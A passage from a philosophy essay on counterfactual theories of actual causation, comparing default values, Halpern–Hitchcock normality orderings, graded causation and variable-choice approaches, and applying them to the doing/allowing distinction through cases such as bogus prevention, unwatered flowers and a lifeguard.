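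The problem remains if defaults are self-sustaining states rather than courses of events. Billy, the hospital patient whose doctor forgot his medicine, was ill to begin with and will stay ill without treatment. If his default is to remain as he was, each of the 100 doctors' failures to treat him is a full cause of his illness the next day. So the labels do not always give omissions a lesser status. They do so when the harm is a departure from the victim's default, and we cannot tell from inertia whether to measure that departure from before or after the trouble began.

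### Deviancy as the unexpected

Andreas and Günther raise further objections to fixed labels in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*. They mainly criticize Gallow's 2021 theory, in which a cause transmits its deviancy to its effect, so both must be deviant. On that theory, an antidote cannot cause a poisoned victim to survive, because survival is a default. Omissions that are defaults cannot be causes either. Gallow had considered dropping the deviancy requirement, but Andreas and Günther reply that he would then have to count every omission on which a harm depends as a cause and give up the idea that causes transmit deviancy.

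Gallow has since revised the theory because of a different case, in which two players win a million dollars if their switches match and the money burns if they don't. The switches start out mismatched. One player flips his to make them match, and the other, who wants the money to burn, flips hers in response. The 2021 theory implied that the first flip caused the money to burn, although it would have burned if neither player had done anything. The later rules avoid this result and also allow an antidote to cause survival.

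Another of Andreas and Günther's objections concerns events that only change the route to an outcome. Paula usually drives through a tunnel to cross a mountain range. One day the tunnel is closed, so she takes the mountain pass. The closure causes her to take the pass but not to cross the mountains. The 2021 theory implies that the closure also causes the crossing, since both are deviant.

Gallow's later rules can give the right answer only with the right default. If Paula's default is to use the tunnel, because that is her habit, her not using it is a deviant consequence of the closure, and we must include it. We then have to switch both routes together, so she takes the tunnel instead of the pass and still crosses. We therefore cannot trace a process from the closure to the crossing. But if the default is that nobody drives anywhere, her not using the tunnel is a default consequence, and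 we may leave it out. If we switch only the pass, she takes neither route and does not cross, so the closure counts as a cause of her crossing. In this example, Paula's habit gives a better default than inertia does.

Andreas and Günther propose that the default is what a person would expect if they knew the rest of the situation but had no belief about whether the candidate cause and the effect occurred. Values contrary to that expectation are deviant. Someone who knows that the coffee contains poison, and has no reason to expect an antidote, will expect the victim to die. Survival is then deviant, and the antidote can cause it.

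Under this proposal, whether the bodyguard's withholding of the antidote can be a cause of the death depends on her role. If nobody expects her to help, both her omission and the death are what one would expect, so there is no deviancy to transmit. If guarding the victim is her job, one expects her to give the antidote and him to live, so her omission and his death are both deviant and the omission can be a cause. Andreas and Günther accept Sarah McGrath's argument that whether an omission is a cause depends on what is normal. They think that a neighbour who broke her promise to water a plant caused its death, and that Vladimir Putin, who didn't water it either, did not. But "expect" could refer to what we predict someone will do or to what we think she ought to do. If the neighbour is known to break her promises, we may predict that she won't water the plant and still think that she ought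 to.

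## Normality orderings and graded causation

A variable keeps its default label whatever the circumstances, but what is normal often depends on them. It is normal for a doctor to treat Billy if the hospital has assigned her to him, and abnormal if it hasn't. Halpern raised this objection to Hall's and Hitchcock's defaults in 2008 and proposed ranking whole worlds by normality instead. A world is an assignment of values to all the endogenous variables in a model. It need not obey the model's equations, so one world in the forest-fire model has a lit match, dry wood and no fire.

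The proposal builds on an observation by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller. When people imagine how an event might not have happened, they tend to change its exceptional features rather than its routine ones. If a man leaves work at 5:30 as usual, runs into unusually bad traffic and gets home ten minutes late, people blame the traffic rather than his failure to leave at 5:20.

### From numbers to a partial ordering

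In the 2008 version, each world has a rank, with higher ranks for less normal worlds. We may use an altered world to show that an outcome depends on a candidate cause only if that world is at least as normal as the actual one. Halpern applied this rule to the hospital with 100 doctors, where the assigned doctor forgets Billy's medicine and nobody else gives it.

| World | Rank |
|---|---|
| No doctor is assigned to Billy and none treats him | 0 |
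| One doctor is assigned and treats him | 1 |
| One doctor is assigned and nobody treats him (the actual case) | 2 |
| One doctor is assigned and a different one treats him | 3 |

To show that Billy's illness depends on the assigned doctor's omission, we move from rank 2 to rank 1, which is allowed. For any other doctor, we would have to move from rank 2 to rank 3, which is not allowed. So only the assigned doctor's omission counts as a cause of Billy's illness, rather than the omissions of all 100 doctors.

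This solution has a gap, because the 2005 HP definition lets us alter other variables too. We could reassign Billy to a second doctor and have her treat him. That world has rank 1, so her omission would count as a cause after all. The 2015 version closes the gap because it doesn't let us change who was assigned.

Halpern considered allowing only worlds that are strictly more normal than the actual one, but rejected this because it gives the wrong result for some elections. If a candidate wins by six votes to five, each of the six votes should count as a cause of the victory. But if all voting patterns are equally normal, no world with a different vote is more normal than the actual one, so no vote would count as a cause.

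Allowing equally normal worlds causes trouble in bogus prevention, where a bodyguard adds an antidote to coffee that nobody has poisoned. Halpern gave rank 0 to worlds with neither poison nor antidote, rank 1 to worlds with one of them, and rank 2 to worlds with both. He concluded that the antidote did not cause the victim to survive, but his ranks don't support this. The world that would show the antidote to be a cause has only the poison. It has the same rank as the actual world, which has only the antidote, so it is allowed.

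Halpern and Hitchcock avoided this problem in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, which first appeared in 2014, by replacing the numbers with a partial preorder. They write s ⪰ s′ to mean that world s is at least as normal as world s′. Every world is at least as normal as itself, and if s ⪰ s′ and s′ ⪰ s″, then s ⪰ s″. They use ⪰ to define s ≻ s′, which means that s is strictly more normal than s′, and s ≡ s′, which means that the two are equally normal.

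Some pairs of worlds may be incomparable, meaning that neither world is at least as normal as the other. This differs from being equally normal, where each is at least as normal as the other. Halpern and Hitchcock expect incomparability when the comparison involves different kinds of norm or the behaviour of different people. As a rule of thumb, one world is more normal than another if at least one variable has a more typical value in it and none has a less typical value. If each world is more typical than the other in some respect, they are incomparable unless there is a particular reason to rank them.

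In bogus prevention, coffee typically contains neither poison nor antidote. The actual world is atypical because the coffee contains the antidote, and the altered world is atypical because it contains the poison, so the two worlds are incomparable. Since the altered world is not at least as normal as the actual one, the antidote is not a cause of the victim's survival. By the same argument, the assassin's restraint is not a cause either, a result Halpern and Hitchcock do not find especially counterintuitive. The forest fire example has the same equations but a different normality ordering. A forest with no lightning, match or fire is more normal than the actual one, so the lightning and the match both remain causes.

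### The extended model

An extended causal model consists of the variables, their equations and a normality ordering. A cause is defined as in the HP definition, except that part (a) of AC2 also requires the altered world in which the outcome does not occur, called a witness, to be at least as normal as the actual world.

The ordering also allows for graded causation, in which one event can be more of a cause than another. A candidate cause may have many witnesses, and its best witness is one that no other witness exceeds in normality. One candidate is a better cause than another if its best witness is more normal. Halpern and Hitchcock predict that people will be more willing to call an event a cause when its best witness is more normal than its rivals'. This would explain why people often name a single cause when the outcome depended on several.

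The ordering has no effect on which counterfactuals are true. Whether the flowers would have lived if someone had watered them depends only on the equations. Peter Menzies and Franz Huber instead use normality to help decide what would have happened. In *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2012) keep the ordering separate from the equations because only the equations describe objective features of a system, which we can test by intervening on it. The ordering may reflect laws, morals or social rules, and no experiment can confirm it.

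They adapt an example from an experiment by Joshua Knobe and B. Fraser on how norms affect causal judgments. A department chair forbids professors to take pens from the office, and Professor Smith takes one anyway. The model has to represent both that Smith would take a pen if the chair introduced the ban and that this would violate a norm. A single ranking cannot represent both, because it would have to treat taking the pen as both the expected response to the ban and a departure from what is normal.

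### The unwatered flowers

A homeowner goes on holiday in hot, dry weather. Her neighbour doesn't water her flowers, and they die. Let H be 1 if the weather is hot, W be 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers, and D be 1 if they die. The equation is

D = H × (1 − W).

The actual values are H = 1, W = 0 and D = 1. The death of the flowers depends on both the heat and the omission:

- **The heat.** If we set H to 0, then D = 0 × 1 = 0. The witness is the cool world, H = 0, W = 0, D = 0.
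- **The omission.** If we set W to 1, then D = 1 × 0 = 0. The witness is the watered world, H = 1, W = 1, D = 0.

Philosophers who agree on all this still disagree about whether the neighbour's omission is a cause. Helen Beebee and Michael Moore deny that omissions cause anything. David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer count them as genuine causes in cases like this one. Phil Dowe and Ned Hall give them a secondary status. Sarah McGrath thinks the answer depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers. Halpern and Hitchcock represent each position with a different ordering of the same three worlds.

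| Position on omissions | Ordering | Is the neighbour's omission a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Never causes | cool ≻ actual ≻ watered | No |
| Always causes | cool ≡ watered ≻ actual | Yes, as much as the heat |
| Secondary causes | cool ≻ watered ⪰ actual | Yes, but less than the heat |
| Causes if they breach a norm | watered ⪰ actual if she was supposed to water; actual ≻ watered if not | Only if she was supposed to water |

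The equation is the same in every row. For those who deny that omissions are causes, not acting is always more normal than acting, so the watered world can never be a witness. Those who think that omissions are always causes may rank the watered world slightly below the cool one instead of level with it. They must also accept that every other neighbour who could have watered the flowers caused them to die, even those nobody had asked. On McGrath's view, a promise or a standing agreement would be enough to make the neighbour's omission a cause. It might also be enough that she saw the flowers wilting and could easily have watered them.

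Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that if she had promised, but everyone knew she was unreliable, people would blame her just as much yet see her omission as less of a cause. Some of the causal responsibility would shift to the homeowner for choosing her.

The orderings show where the four positions differ but give no reason to prefer any of them. Someone who thinks absences cannot cause anything may also object to the translation, because their claim is about what absences are, not how typical they are.

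In the two drownings, the push is a cause under all four positions, because not pushing a non-swimmer into deep water is more normal than pushing him. The failure to rescue is a cause under only some of them. If omissions are never causes, the pusher causes a death and the bystander doesn't. McGrath's view instead separates people who breach a norm from people who don't, so it groups a lifeguard who fails to act with the pusher.

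### Background conditions

A fire needs both a lit match and oxygen. The witness for the match is a world with oxygen but no lit match, which is ordinary. The witness for the oxygen is a world with a lit match but no oxygen. This world is much less normal than the actual one, so the oxygen is only a background condition. But if the fire breaks out in a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, the ordering changes and the oxygen becomes a cause.

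Many philosophers would call this a mistake. John Stuart Mill thought that, philosophically speaking, we have no right to call one necessary condition the cause and leave out the others. Lewis described such choices as "invidious discrimination". On their view, the oxygen is also a cause of the fire, but people don't bother to mention it.

Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations already treat all the conditions equally. They argue that actual causation is a more specialized notion that needs to be selective, because people use it to assign responsibility after the event. Their stronger point is that the considerations that favour the match over the oxygen also distinguish isomorphic cases. If normality only affects what is worth mentioning, a critic who keeps the same variables and the HP definition must accept that an antidote really did cause the victim to survive even though there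 was no poison.

### Long chains and later agents

Normality can also explain why an event may seem less of a cause when its effects are remote. In Halpern and Hitchcock's account of Regina v. Faulkner, an 1877 Irish case, a lit match set fire to a cask of rum on a ship. The ship burned, Lloyd's suffered a large insurance loss, and a ruined insurance executive killed himself. His widow sued, but the court ruled that the negligent lighting of the match was not a legal cause of his death.

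The death depended on the match and four other conditions: there was rum nearby, other flammable material was near the rum, Lloyd's had insured the ship, and the executive was mentally unstable. Halpern and Hitchcock treat all five as atypical. In any witness for the match, the other four must still hold, because if any one were missing, the executive would have lived whether or not anyone lit the match. To show that the death depended on Lloyd's loss, we have to keep only his instability. We can suppose that there was no match, rum, other flammable material or insurance.

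The best witness for the loss is therefore much more normal, so the loss is a better cause of the death than the match is. The match still counts as a cause, since its witness is more normal than the actual world. It is a weaker cause because of the number of unusual circumstances needed to connect it to the death, not because of the number of steps or the time that passed.

The same method applies to a legal rule about later wrongdoers. Suppose Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. In law, Anne's negligence is a cause of the fire if Bob was careless, but not if he was malicious. Halpern and Hitchcock treat malice as less typical than Anne's negligence, and Bob's failure to notice the petrol as more typical than either. If Bob is malicious, a world without his malice but with Anne's negligence is more normal than a world without her negligence but with his malice,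 so his malice is the better cause. If he is careless, Anne's negligence is the better cause. Unlike the legal rule, the theory counts her negligence as a cause in both cases and changes only its grade.

### Building an ordering from single variables

Nobody could rank all these worlds one by one. A model with only five two-valued variables has 32 worlds, and there are about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways to put them in strict order. In their companion paper, Halpern and Hitchcock show how to generate the ordering from a few statements about single variables. Each variable has a table giving the plausibility of its values, conditional on the variables that it depends on. Plausibility works like probability but doesn't require numbers, and two plausibilities may be incomparable. Two default rules fill in most of the tables:

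- **Normal causality:** a variable typically obeys its equation, and violations are atypical.
- **Minimality:** plausibilities for different variables are incomparable unless the modeller says otherwise.

When lightning or a match is enough to start a forest fire, the whole extended model fits into three lines:

FF = max(L, M)

L = 0 is more typical than L = 1

M = 0 is more typical than M = 1

These lines determine how all eight worlds compare. A world with a match, a fire and no lightning is more normal than one with a match, a fire and lightning, because it has one fewer atypical value. It is also more normal than a world with a match, no lightning and no fire, because that world violates the equation. But it is incomparable with a world where lightning alone starts a fire. The two become comparable if we add that arson is more atypical than lightning, and that the absence of arson is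 more typical than the absence of lightning. A fire started by lightning is then more normal than one started by an arsonist.

The advantage is that people can argue about each input separately. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine a lawyer in an arson trial who argues that nobody could have foreseen the lightning, that the law prohibited lighting fires in the forest at that time of year, and that doing so was likely to start a forest fire. She can use a norm only if it is possible to tell whether someone has broken it before deciding what caused what. A ban on taking pens qualifies, but a rule such as "don't cause problems" does not. For the same reason, "do no harm" cannot be the norm if we are using the ordering to decide who caused the harm.

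### Witnesses that violate an equation

The normal-causality rule creates difficulties when a witness violates an equation. In the poisoning with a backup, the witness is a world where neither assassin poisons the drink, although under the backup's equation, she poisons it if the first assassin doesn't. Halpern and Hitchcock still treat this world as more normal than the actual one, because people don't typically poison drinks.

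In the faked rescue, the second bodyguard adds poison only because the first has added an antidote. The witness is a world with poison and no antidote. If we look only at typical values, this world is more normal than the actual one, because both contain poison but only the actual one contains an antidote. The antidote would then be a cause of the victim's survival, the verdict the ordering was meant to avoid.

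Halpern and Hitchcock's solution is to rank the ways the second bodyguard might behave. They treat never adding poison as most typical, adding it only after the antidote as less typical, and adding it regardless as least typical. The witness requires him to add poison regardless, so the witness is no longer more normal than the actual world, and the antidote is not a cause. This ranking is a reasonable description of the bodyguard's intentions, but it requires someone to decide case by case whether violating an equation makes a world less normal.

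Rosenberg and Glymour press this point against Halpern's 2016 book, which combines the ordering with his 2015 definition. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Hers shatters it, and his would have if hers had missed. In the witness world for Suzy's throw, she doesn't throw, and Billy throws but doesn't hit the bottle. This seems abnormal, since Billy is an accurate thrower. But if it is, Suzy's throw is a cause only together with Billy's. Halpern replies that the witness world "does not seem so abnormal", which Rosenberg and Glymour regard as assuming whatever the theory needs.

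The problem also affects ordinary chains. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (Beckers and Vennekens 2015) gives an abstract example that would fit a patient with a rare infection whose doctor always treats it. The patient survives if he has no infection or if the doctor treats him. He catches the infection, gets the treatment and survives. The treatment plainly saved him, but the only witness is a world where he has the infection and the doctor doesn't treat him. That world violates the equation for the doctor's behaviour, so it is less normal than the actual world and the treatment does not count as a cause.

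Regina v. Faulkner raises the same difficulty under the 2015 definition, which rules out supposing that there was no match or no rum. To test whether Lloyd's loss was a cause, we must imagine that the insured ship burns and Lloyd's loses nothing. If violating an equation is abnormal, this scenario cannot be a witness. Lloyd's loss is then not a cause of the executive's death, but lighting the match still is, which is the reverse of what Halpern and Hitchcock wanted.

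Halpern's book includes an alternative that compares sets of contexts instead of single worlds. As Rosenberg and Glymour describe it, we check whether the most normal context in which the witness's conditions hold is at least as normal as the actual context. No equation has to fail, because the equations determine what happens in each context. This seems to help in Suzy's case, because the contexts in which she doesn't throw and Billy's rock doesn't hit include one where neither of them throws.

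Researchers have not agreed on one amendment. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025), which develops algorithms for finding causes, uses the HP definition as its baseline and treats normality as an optional change to AC2. It notes that there is no consensus on a definitive formalization.

### Typical causes and probabilities

The requirement that a witness be at least as normal as the actual world also has the awkward consequence that there may be no causes at all when everything happens as it normally does. Suppose summers are always hot where the homeowner lives and nobody expects the neighbour to help. The cool world and the watered world are then both less normal than the actual one, so neither the heat nor the omission is a cause of the flowers' death. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) reports a similar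 failure in a setting with several decision-makers. With a normality ordering added, nothing counts as a cause under any of the three versions of the HP definition in a case where there is arguably one.

Halpern discusses a gardener who waters her plants as usual. Not watering them would be less normal, so her watering does not count as a cause of their survival. He responds by ranking candidate causes by how normal the world would be without each one. A world where she doesn't water the plants is more normal than one without sunlight or soil nutrients, so her watering is the best cause. But as Rosenberg and Glymour point out, whether an event is a cause then depends on which other candidates it is compared with.

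Beckers and Vennekens think the underlying problem is that the ordering has no quantities. They imagine a contest in which you win a car if a ten-sided die lands on 1. If it doesn't, you get a hundred more throws and win only if none of them lands on 1. Your first throw lands on 1, and you win. Without that throw you would almost certainly have lost, since the chance of a hundred throws without a 1 is about 1 in 38,000. But in any world where you lose, some later throw must land on 1, and landing on 1 is atypical. None of these worlds is at least as normal as the actual one, so the winning throw does not count as a cause.

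Dropping that requirement would not be enough, because the grading depends only on the best witness. The most likely way to lose is to throw something other than 1 and then a 1, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. This makes the winning throw look like a very minor cause. The relevant alternative is losing in any way, so Beckers and Vennekens add up the probabilities of all the witnesses.

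Their solution uses CP-logic, a language of causal laws in which each law assigns probabilities to its possible effects. A law can also carry a norm, which is a second probability for how things ought to go. It doesn't affect what actually happens, but replaces the statistical probability when we assess causes. This separates the two kinds of normality that Halpern and Hitchcock combine in one ordering. The strength of a cause is

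(probability that the outcome fails if we prevent the cause) × (probability that the cause does not occur).

For the first factor, they hold fixed some of what actually happened, to deal with preemption. The winning throw has a strength of about 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. If the first throw wins on any number below 7, the win is no longer surprising, and the strength falls to about 0.4. Under Halpern and Hitchcock's requirement, such a typical throw could not be a cause at all.

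We can apply this to the flowers by treating the neighbour's omission as the candidate cause. Suppose neighbours who have no duty to water someone else's flowers do so one time in a hundred. The flowers would have lived if she had watered them, so her omission has a strength of 1 × 0.01 = 0.01. If she has promised to water them, a strict norm sets the probability of watering at 1, even if she usually breaks her promises, so her omission has a strength of 1.

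The drawback is that someone has to supply the numbers. This is easy for a strict promise, but a stranger's duty to help when it would take little effort might need a value between 0.01 and 1, and Beckers and Vennekens give no method for choosing it. Their definition also counts anything with a strength above zero as a cause, so the unasked neighbour is a cause of the flowers' death to a very small degree. Anyone who wants a sharp line between her and the promise-breaker must add a threshold.

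## Choosing better variables instead of adding defaults

Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, argue that causal models do not need information about what is normal. They suspect that when two cases have the same equations but seem to have different causes, at least one of the models leaves out something important. If so, better variables might distinguish the cases.

Fischer's *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement* finds three objections to defaults in Blanchard and Schaffer's chapter. Defaults are unnecessary, they argue, because generally accepted rules for choosing variables already remove the isomorphisms. Defaults are also unclear, since what is usual, legal and morally right can conflict. Blanchard and Schaffer say that defaults "come close to a free parameter", which would let a theorist write in any verdict she likes. They also think defaults get the psychology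 wrong. People do call norm-breakers causes more readily, but Blanchard and Schaffer treat this as a bias that interferes with a norm-free concept of causation. Nappo's *Causal Models and Default* (2016) quotes an earlier draft in which they compare this bias to similar effects on judgments of probability, which nobody would respond to by adding defaults to the probability calculus.

A model is apt if we can rely on it to work out what caused what. It must at least be accurate, meaning that it has the right actual values and its equations correctly describe what would have happened otherwise. Fischer and McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, report Blanchard and Schaffer's further conditions:

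- The values of each variable exclude one another and cover every way the event could have gone.
- Different variables represent distinct events, so that neither is part of the other or logically implies it.
- No variable has a value that "we are not willing to take seriously".
- There are enough variables to capture the essential structure of the situation.
- Adding more variables would not overturn the verdicts.

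### Did the antidote neutralise anything?

In bogus prevention, a bodyguard adds an antidote to coffee that nobody has poisoned. Blanchard and Schaffer object that the usual three-variable model leaves out whether the antidote neutralised any poison. Let A be 1 if the assassin adds poison, B be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, PN be 1 if the antidote neutralises poison, and VS be 1 if the victim survives. The equations are

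PN = A × B

VS = max(1 − A, PN).

| Situation | A | B | PN | VS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Poison and antidote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poison, no antidote | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poison and antidote, PN held at 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Survival can depend on the antidote only if there is poison, so we test the antidote under the 2005 HP definition by setting A to 1. The victim then dies without the antidote (third row), so part (a) of AC2 holds. Part (b) must also hold when PN is kept at its actual value, 0, but the victim then dies even with the antidote (fourth row), so part (b) fails. Moving PN into W does not help, because the antidote affects survival only through PN and makes no difference once PN is fixed. The antidote is therefore not a cause.

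The 2015 version gives the same result. In the three-variable model, the antidote and the assassin's restraint were each part of a cause. With PN added, the restraint is a cause by itself, because the victim dies if we hold PN at 0 and set A to 1. AC3 then excludes the antidote as an irrelevant part.

The new model has the same structure as the story in which Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's arrives. The assassin's restraint corresponds to Suzy's throw, the antidote to Billy's throw, and neutralisation to Billy's rock hitting the bottle. This isomorphism is harmless because people name the restraint and Suzy's throw as causes, but not the antidote or Billy's throw. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) had already drawn the general lesson from the rock example that, to show that one event and not another was the cause, a model needs a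 variable whose value depends on which of them it was. A lawyer relies on such a variable when she argues that her client did not fire the bullet because it entered from the left, where the client was not standing.

The repair does not work for the faked rescue, in which someone adds poison only because a bodyguard has already added an antidote. If we hold the poison at its actual value and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote still counts as a cause of his survival. Blanchard and Schaffer reply that, with the extra variable, the case is at least no longer isomorphic to the backup assassin case, so a better definition of causation could treat the two differently. They also suggest that people resist calling the antidote a cause because it sounds like giving the bodyguard credit. McDonald accepts that the antidote is a cause, but concedes that theories with defaults keep an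 advantage for anyone who does not.

### Which variables to include

"Essential structure" is vague enough that a modeller could keep adding variables until the model gave the verdict she wanted. McDonald proposes a more precise rule, which she calls Evident Mediation. Suppose we add a variable Y between X and Z, so that X appears in Y's equation and Y appears in Z's. If X drops out of Z's equation, Y fully mediates between them, and we can leave Y out. For example, once we know whether Suzy's rock hit the window, her throw makes no further difference to whether the window breaks. If X stays in Z's equation, Y only partially mediates. Evident Mediation requires a model to include every event that a partially mediating variable would represent, provided that the model stays accurate.

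PN meets this description because A appears in both its equation and the equation for VS. But a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire would only lengthen an existing path, so the forest-fire model can omit it. Halpern and Hitchcock had suggested that extra variables affect the verdicts only if they change the pattern of paths, and McDonald sees her rule as one way to make this precise. Her rule also covers other safeguards against threats that never arise, such as a neighbourhood patrol on a night when no burglar comes.

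McDonald admits that we may overlook a variable the rule requires. One sign is that the model conflicts with our intuitions about causes. But if we treat every conflict as evidence of a missing variable, we can never use the theory to correct an intuition. She replies that anyone who rejects a verdict has to say which variable is missing. This demand is reasonable, and it is easy to meet for bogus prevention.

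### Trains, engineers and a dog

Nappo objects that theorists choose defaults to fit the verdict they want. In one of his examples, a switch sends a train at random along a mountain line or a coastal line. One day the coastal line is blocked, the switch selects the mountain line, and the train arrives. Nappo thinks the switch's position was a cause of the arrival. Neither position is more usual, proper or natural than the other. If we rank the world where this train gets stuck as less normal than the actual one, because trains normally arrive, then that world cannot be a witness, and the switch's position does not count as a cause. We could rank the two worlds as equally normal, but Nappo argues that our only reason to do so would be that we already know which verdict we want.

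In another version the mountain line is blocked, and engineers clear it just in time. Clearing lines may be rare for them, but it is also their job, so the action can be abnormal by one norm and normal by another. Nappo then supposes that they activate the clearing system every day as a precaution. Their action is now normal, so it cannot count as a cause under the ordering, although it plainly prevented an accident on the day of the block. The same difficulty arises with the gardener whose routine watering keeps her plants alive.

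Nappo's last example is meant to show that defaults do not even solve the problem of isomorphism. Suzy throws a ball to Billy. Someone has raised a transparent partition between them, but Billy's dog catches the ball before it reaches the partition. It seems clear that the partition did not stop the ball from reaching Billy. But both the partition and the catch are abnormal, so a world with neither can be a witness, and the partition counts as a cause.

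Nappo adds a variable for whether the ball hits the partition and says that the verdict stays the same. I think he is wrong, because he overlooks part of AC2(b). The ball did not actually hit the partition. If we hold that fixed and suppose that the dog doesn't jump, the ball reaches Billy even though the partition is up. Part (b) fails, just as it did for the antidote, so the partition is not a cause. This example therefore supports Blanchard and Schaffer's strategy more than Nappo allows.

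### Judgment in the choice of variables

Blanchard and Schaffer use the condition about serious possibilities to deal with omissions. Some flowers would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but people blame only the gardener. Blanchard and Schaffer say we cannot seriously imagine the Queen "popping by, watering can in hand", so no apt model has a variable for her watering the flowers, and her omission cannot be a cause.

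Fischer objects that this brings normality back in. By the same rule, someone with the odd belief that watering the flowers is the Queen's job and not the gardener's should build a model with a variable for the Queen and none for the gardener. Unclear or biased ideas about normality then affect the whole model instead of a separate ranking. Nappo similarly argues that we rely on normality whether we rank the Queen's watering as abnormal or leave it out of the model. McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, points out that anyone who thinks causation is independent of human minds needs a standard of seriousness that is also independent of them.

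Even a model's accuracy may depend on which possibilities we allow. McDonald considers a train that is switched onto the right track but would reach the station on either track. If we treat "the left track is occupied" and "the right track is occupied" as distinct variables, we can set the switch to the left while holding the left track empty. No train then arrives, so the switch's being set to the right counts as a cause of the arrival. If there can be only one train and it must be on one of the tracks, the two variables are not distinct and this test is not allowed. McDonald concludes in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* that a model is accurate only relative to a space of possibilities.

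Halpern and Hitchcock accepted in 2011 that the choice of variables is partly subjective, but they thought people could still criticise it rationally. If a verdict keeps changing as we add variables, a lawyer can object to a model that stops at a convenient point. Variables also need enough values. If soldiers obey a major over a sergeant when their orders conflict, a model in which the only possible order is to march cannot represent this. Halpern and Hitchcock also use defaults, although they admit that these make a model harder to justify by adding another choice to defend. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern 2014) shows that several supposed counterexamples to the HP definition each fit two different stories, which we can distinguish by adding variables.

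Some of these choices depend on norms more than others. People with different morals can agree on whether an antidote neutralised any poison, because that is a question of chemistry. Whether to take the Queen's gardening seriously is much closer to a question about what is normal. So better variables remove the need for defaults in bogus prevention, but in the Queen's case they mostly hide that need.

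Fischer thinks keeping defaults separate helps people see what they disagree about. In a 2017 report, the European border agency Frontex said that rescue missions near Libya encouraged smugglers to organise more dangerous crossings, and linked this to a rise in migrant deaths. Fischer reads the reply by the research group Forensic Oceanography as an attack on Frontex's causal model. In other disputes, people may agree about the facts and differ only about what is normal. If each side leaves out of its model whatever it does not take seriously, it is hard to tell which kind of dispute they are having.

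### If omissions are causes after all

The condition about serious possibilities rules out the Queen's failure to water the flowers as a cause of their death, but each neighbour's failure still counts as a cause. Without defaults, the pusher and the bystander also both cause a death, so doing harm must differ from allowing it in some way other than whether the agent caused the harm.

Lewis and Schaffer already count such omissions as causes, but anyone who does has to explain why people hesitate to call the bystander a cause. Lewis could say that he is a cause not worth mentioning, like the oxygen in a fire. If Blanchard and Schaffer are right about bias, people who deny that the bystander is a cause are making a mistake. Nappo suggests that normality helps people choose, from all the factors that made a difference, the ones worth blaming or changing. All three explanations are more plausible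 once an extra variable has dealt with bogus prevention, because isomorphic cases of that kind were the main argument against them.

We can give up defaults and still treat the two drownings as structurally different. McDonald does not intend her rule to solve problems about omissions, but we can apply it here. Let E be 1 if the victim gets back to the bank from the water, and let N now be 1 if the bystander does not reach down. P, S, W and D still stand for the push, the inability to swim, being in deep water and drowning.

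| | Push | Failure to rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Getting back to the bank | E = P × (1 − S) | E = W × (1 − N) |
| Drowning | D = P × (1 − E) | D = W × (1 − E) |

E partially mediates in both models, so the rule requires it. The push now has a path to the drowning that does not go through E, because it puts the victim in danger. The bystander's omission affects the drowning only through E, by leaving an existing danger in place. Swapping 0 and 1 would not change this difference.

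Both agents are still causes, and the difference between them does not match the difference between acts and omissions. Dalton acted when he disabled a museum's alarm the night before James robbed it, but he is in the same position as the bystander because he affected the theft only by keeping the alarm silent. Hitchcock's test also groups Dalton with the bystander, but it needs defaults to do so. The lifeguard and the stranger on the bank still have the same equations, because none of these variables represents whose job it was to help.

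## Turning a causal verdict into a verdict of doing or allowing

We can use a causal model that includes norms to judge whether a bystander's failure to rescue someone caused a death. We need a further rule to decide from that verdict whether the bystander did harm or allowed it. We could base such a rule on normality orderings, default values or graded causation.

### Three candidate rules

Each rule applies only when the harm depends on the agent's conduct, which we can check with the HP definition before adding any norms. This covers ordinary but-for dependence. It also covers the poisoning with a backup, since the death depends on the first assassin's act once we hold the backup at her actual inaction. The rules divide these cases as follows:

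- **The cause rule** uses the normality ordering. The agent does harm if some witness (a world where he behaves differently and the harm does not occur) is at least as normal as the actual world. His conduct is then an actual cause in Halpern and Hitchcock's extended sense. If every witness is less normal, he allows the harm.
- **The departure rule** uses default values. The agent does harm if the harm depends on a deviant value of his variable, and allows it if the harm depends on a default value. Unlike Hitchcock's test of self-contained networks, this rule ignores the defaults of everything between the agent and the harm.
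- **The threshold rule** uses grades. The agent does harm if his conduct is a strong enough cause, and allows it if the harm depends on his conduct more weakly.

None of these rules is an established theory of doing and allowing. Halpern and Hitchcock offer their normality clause and their grades as an account of causal judgment, and the cause rule and the threshold rule apply them to doing and allowing as a test. The departure rule resembles older proposals by Alan Donagan and Frances Kamm. Donagan asked whether the harm would have occurred if the agent had abstained from intervening in the course of nature, and Kamm's baseline is what would happen if the agent did not intervene.

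The threshold rule also needs a scale. A normality ordering compares worlds within one model and leaves some of them incomparable, so it does not supply a single cut-off for every case. Beckers and Vennekens's measure of causal strength gives a number between 0 and 1. When the harm would certainly not occur without the conduct, this number is the probability that the conduct does not occur. That probability comes from statistics or from a norm. Suppose we put the threshold at 0.5.

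### The lifeguard

Let F be 1 if a swimmer is in difficulty, R be 1 if the person on the bank rescues him, and D be 1 if he drowns. The equation is

D = F × (1 − R).

The swimmer is in difficulty and nobody rescues him, so D = 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. If we set R to 1, D = 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. The death therefore depends on the failure to rescue, and the witness is the world F = 1, R = 1, D = 0.

Suppose the person on the bank is a passer-by, and the water is so rough that nobody expects him to go in. Not rescuing is then the default, so the witness world is less normal than the actual world. His omission is therefore not a cause, and under the cause rule he allows the death.

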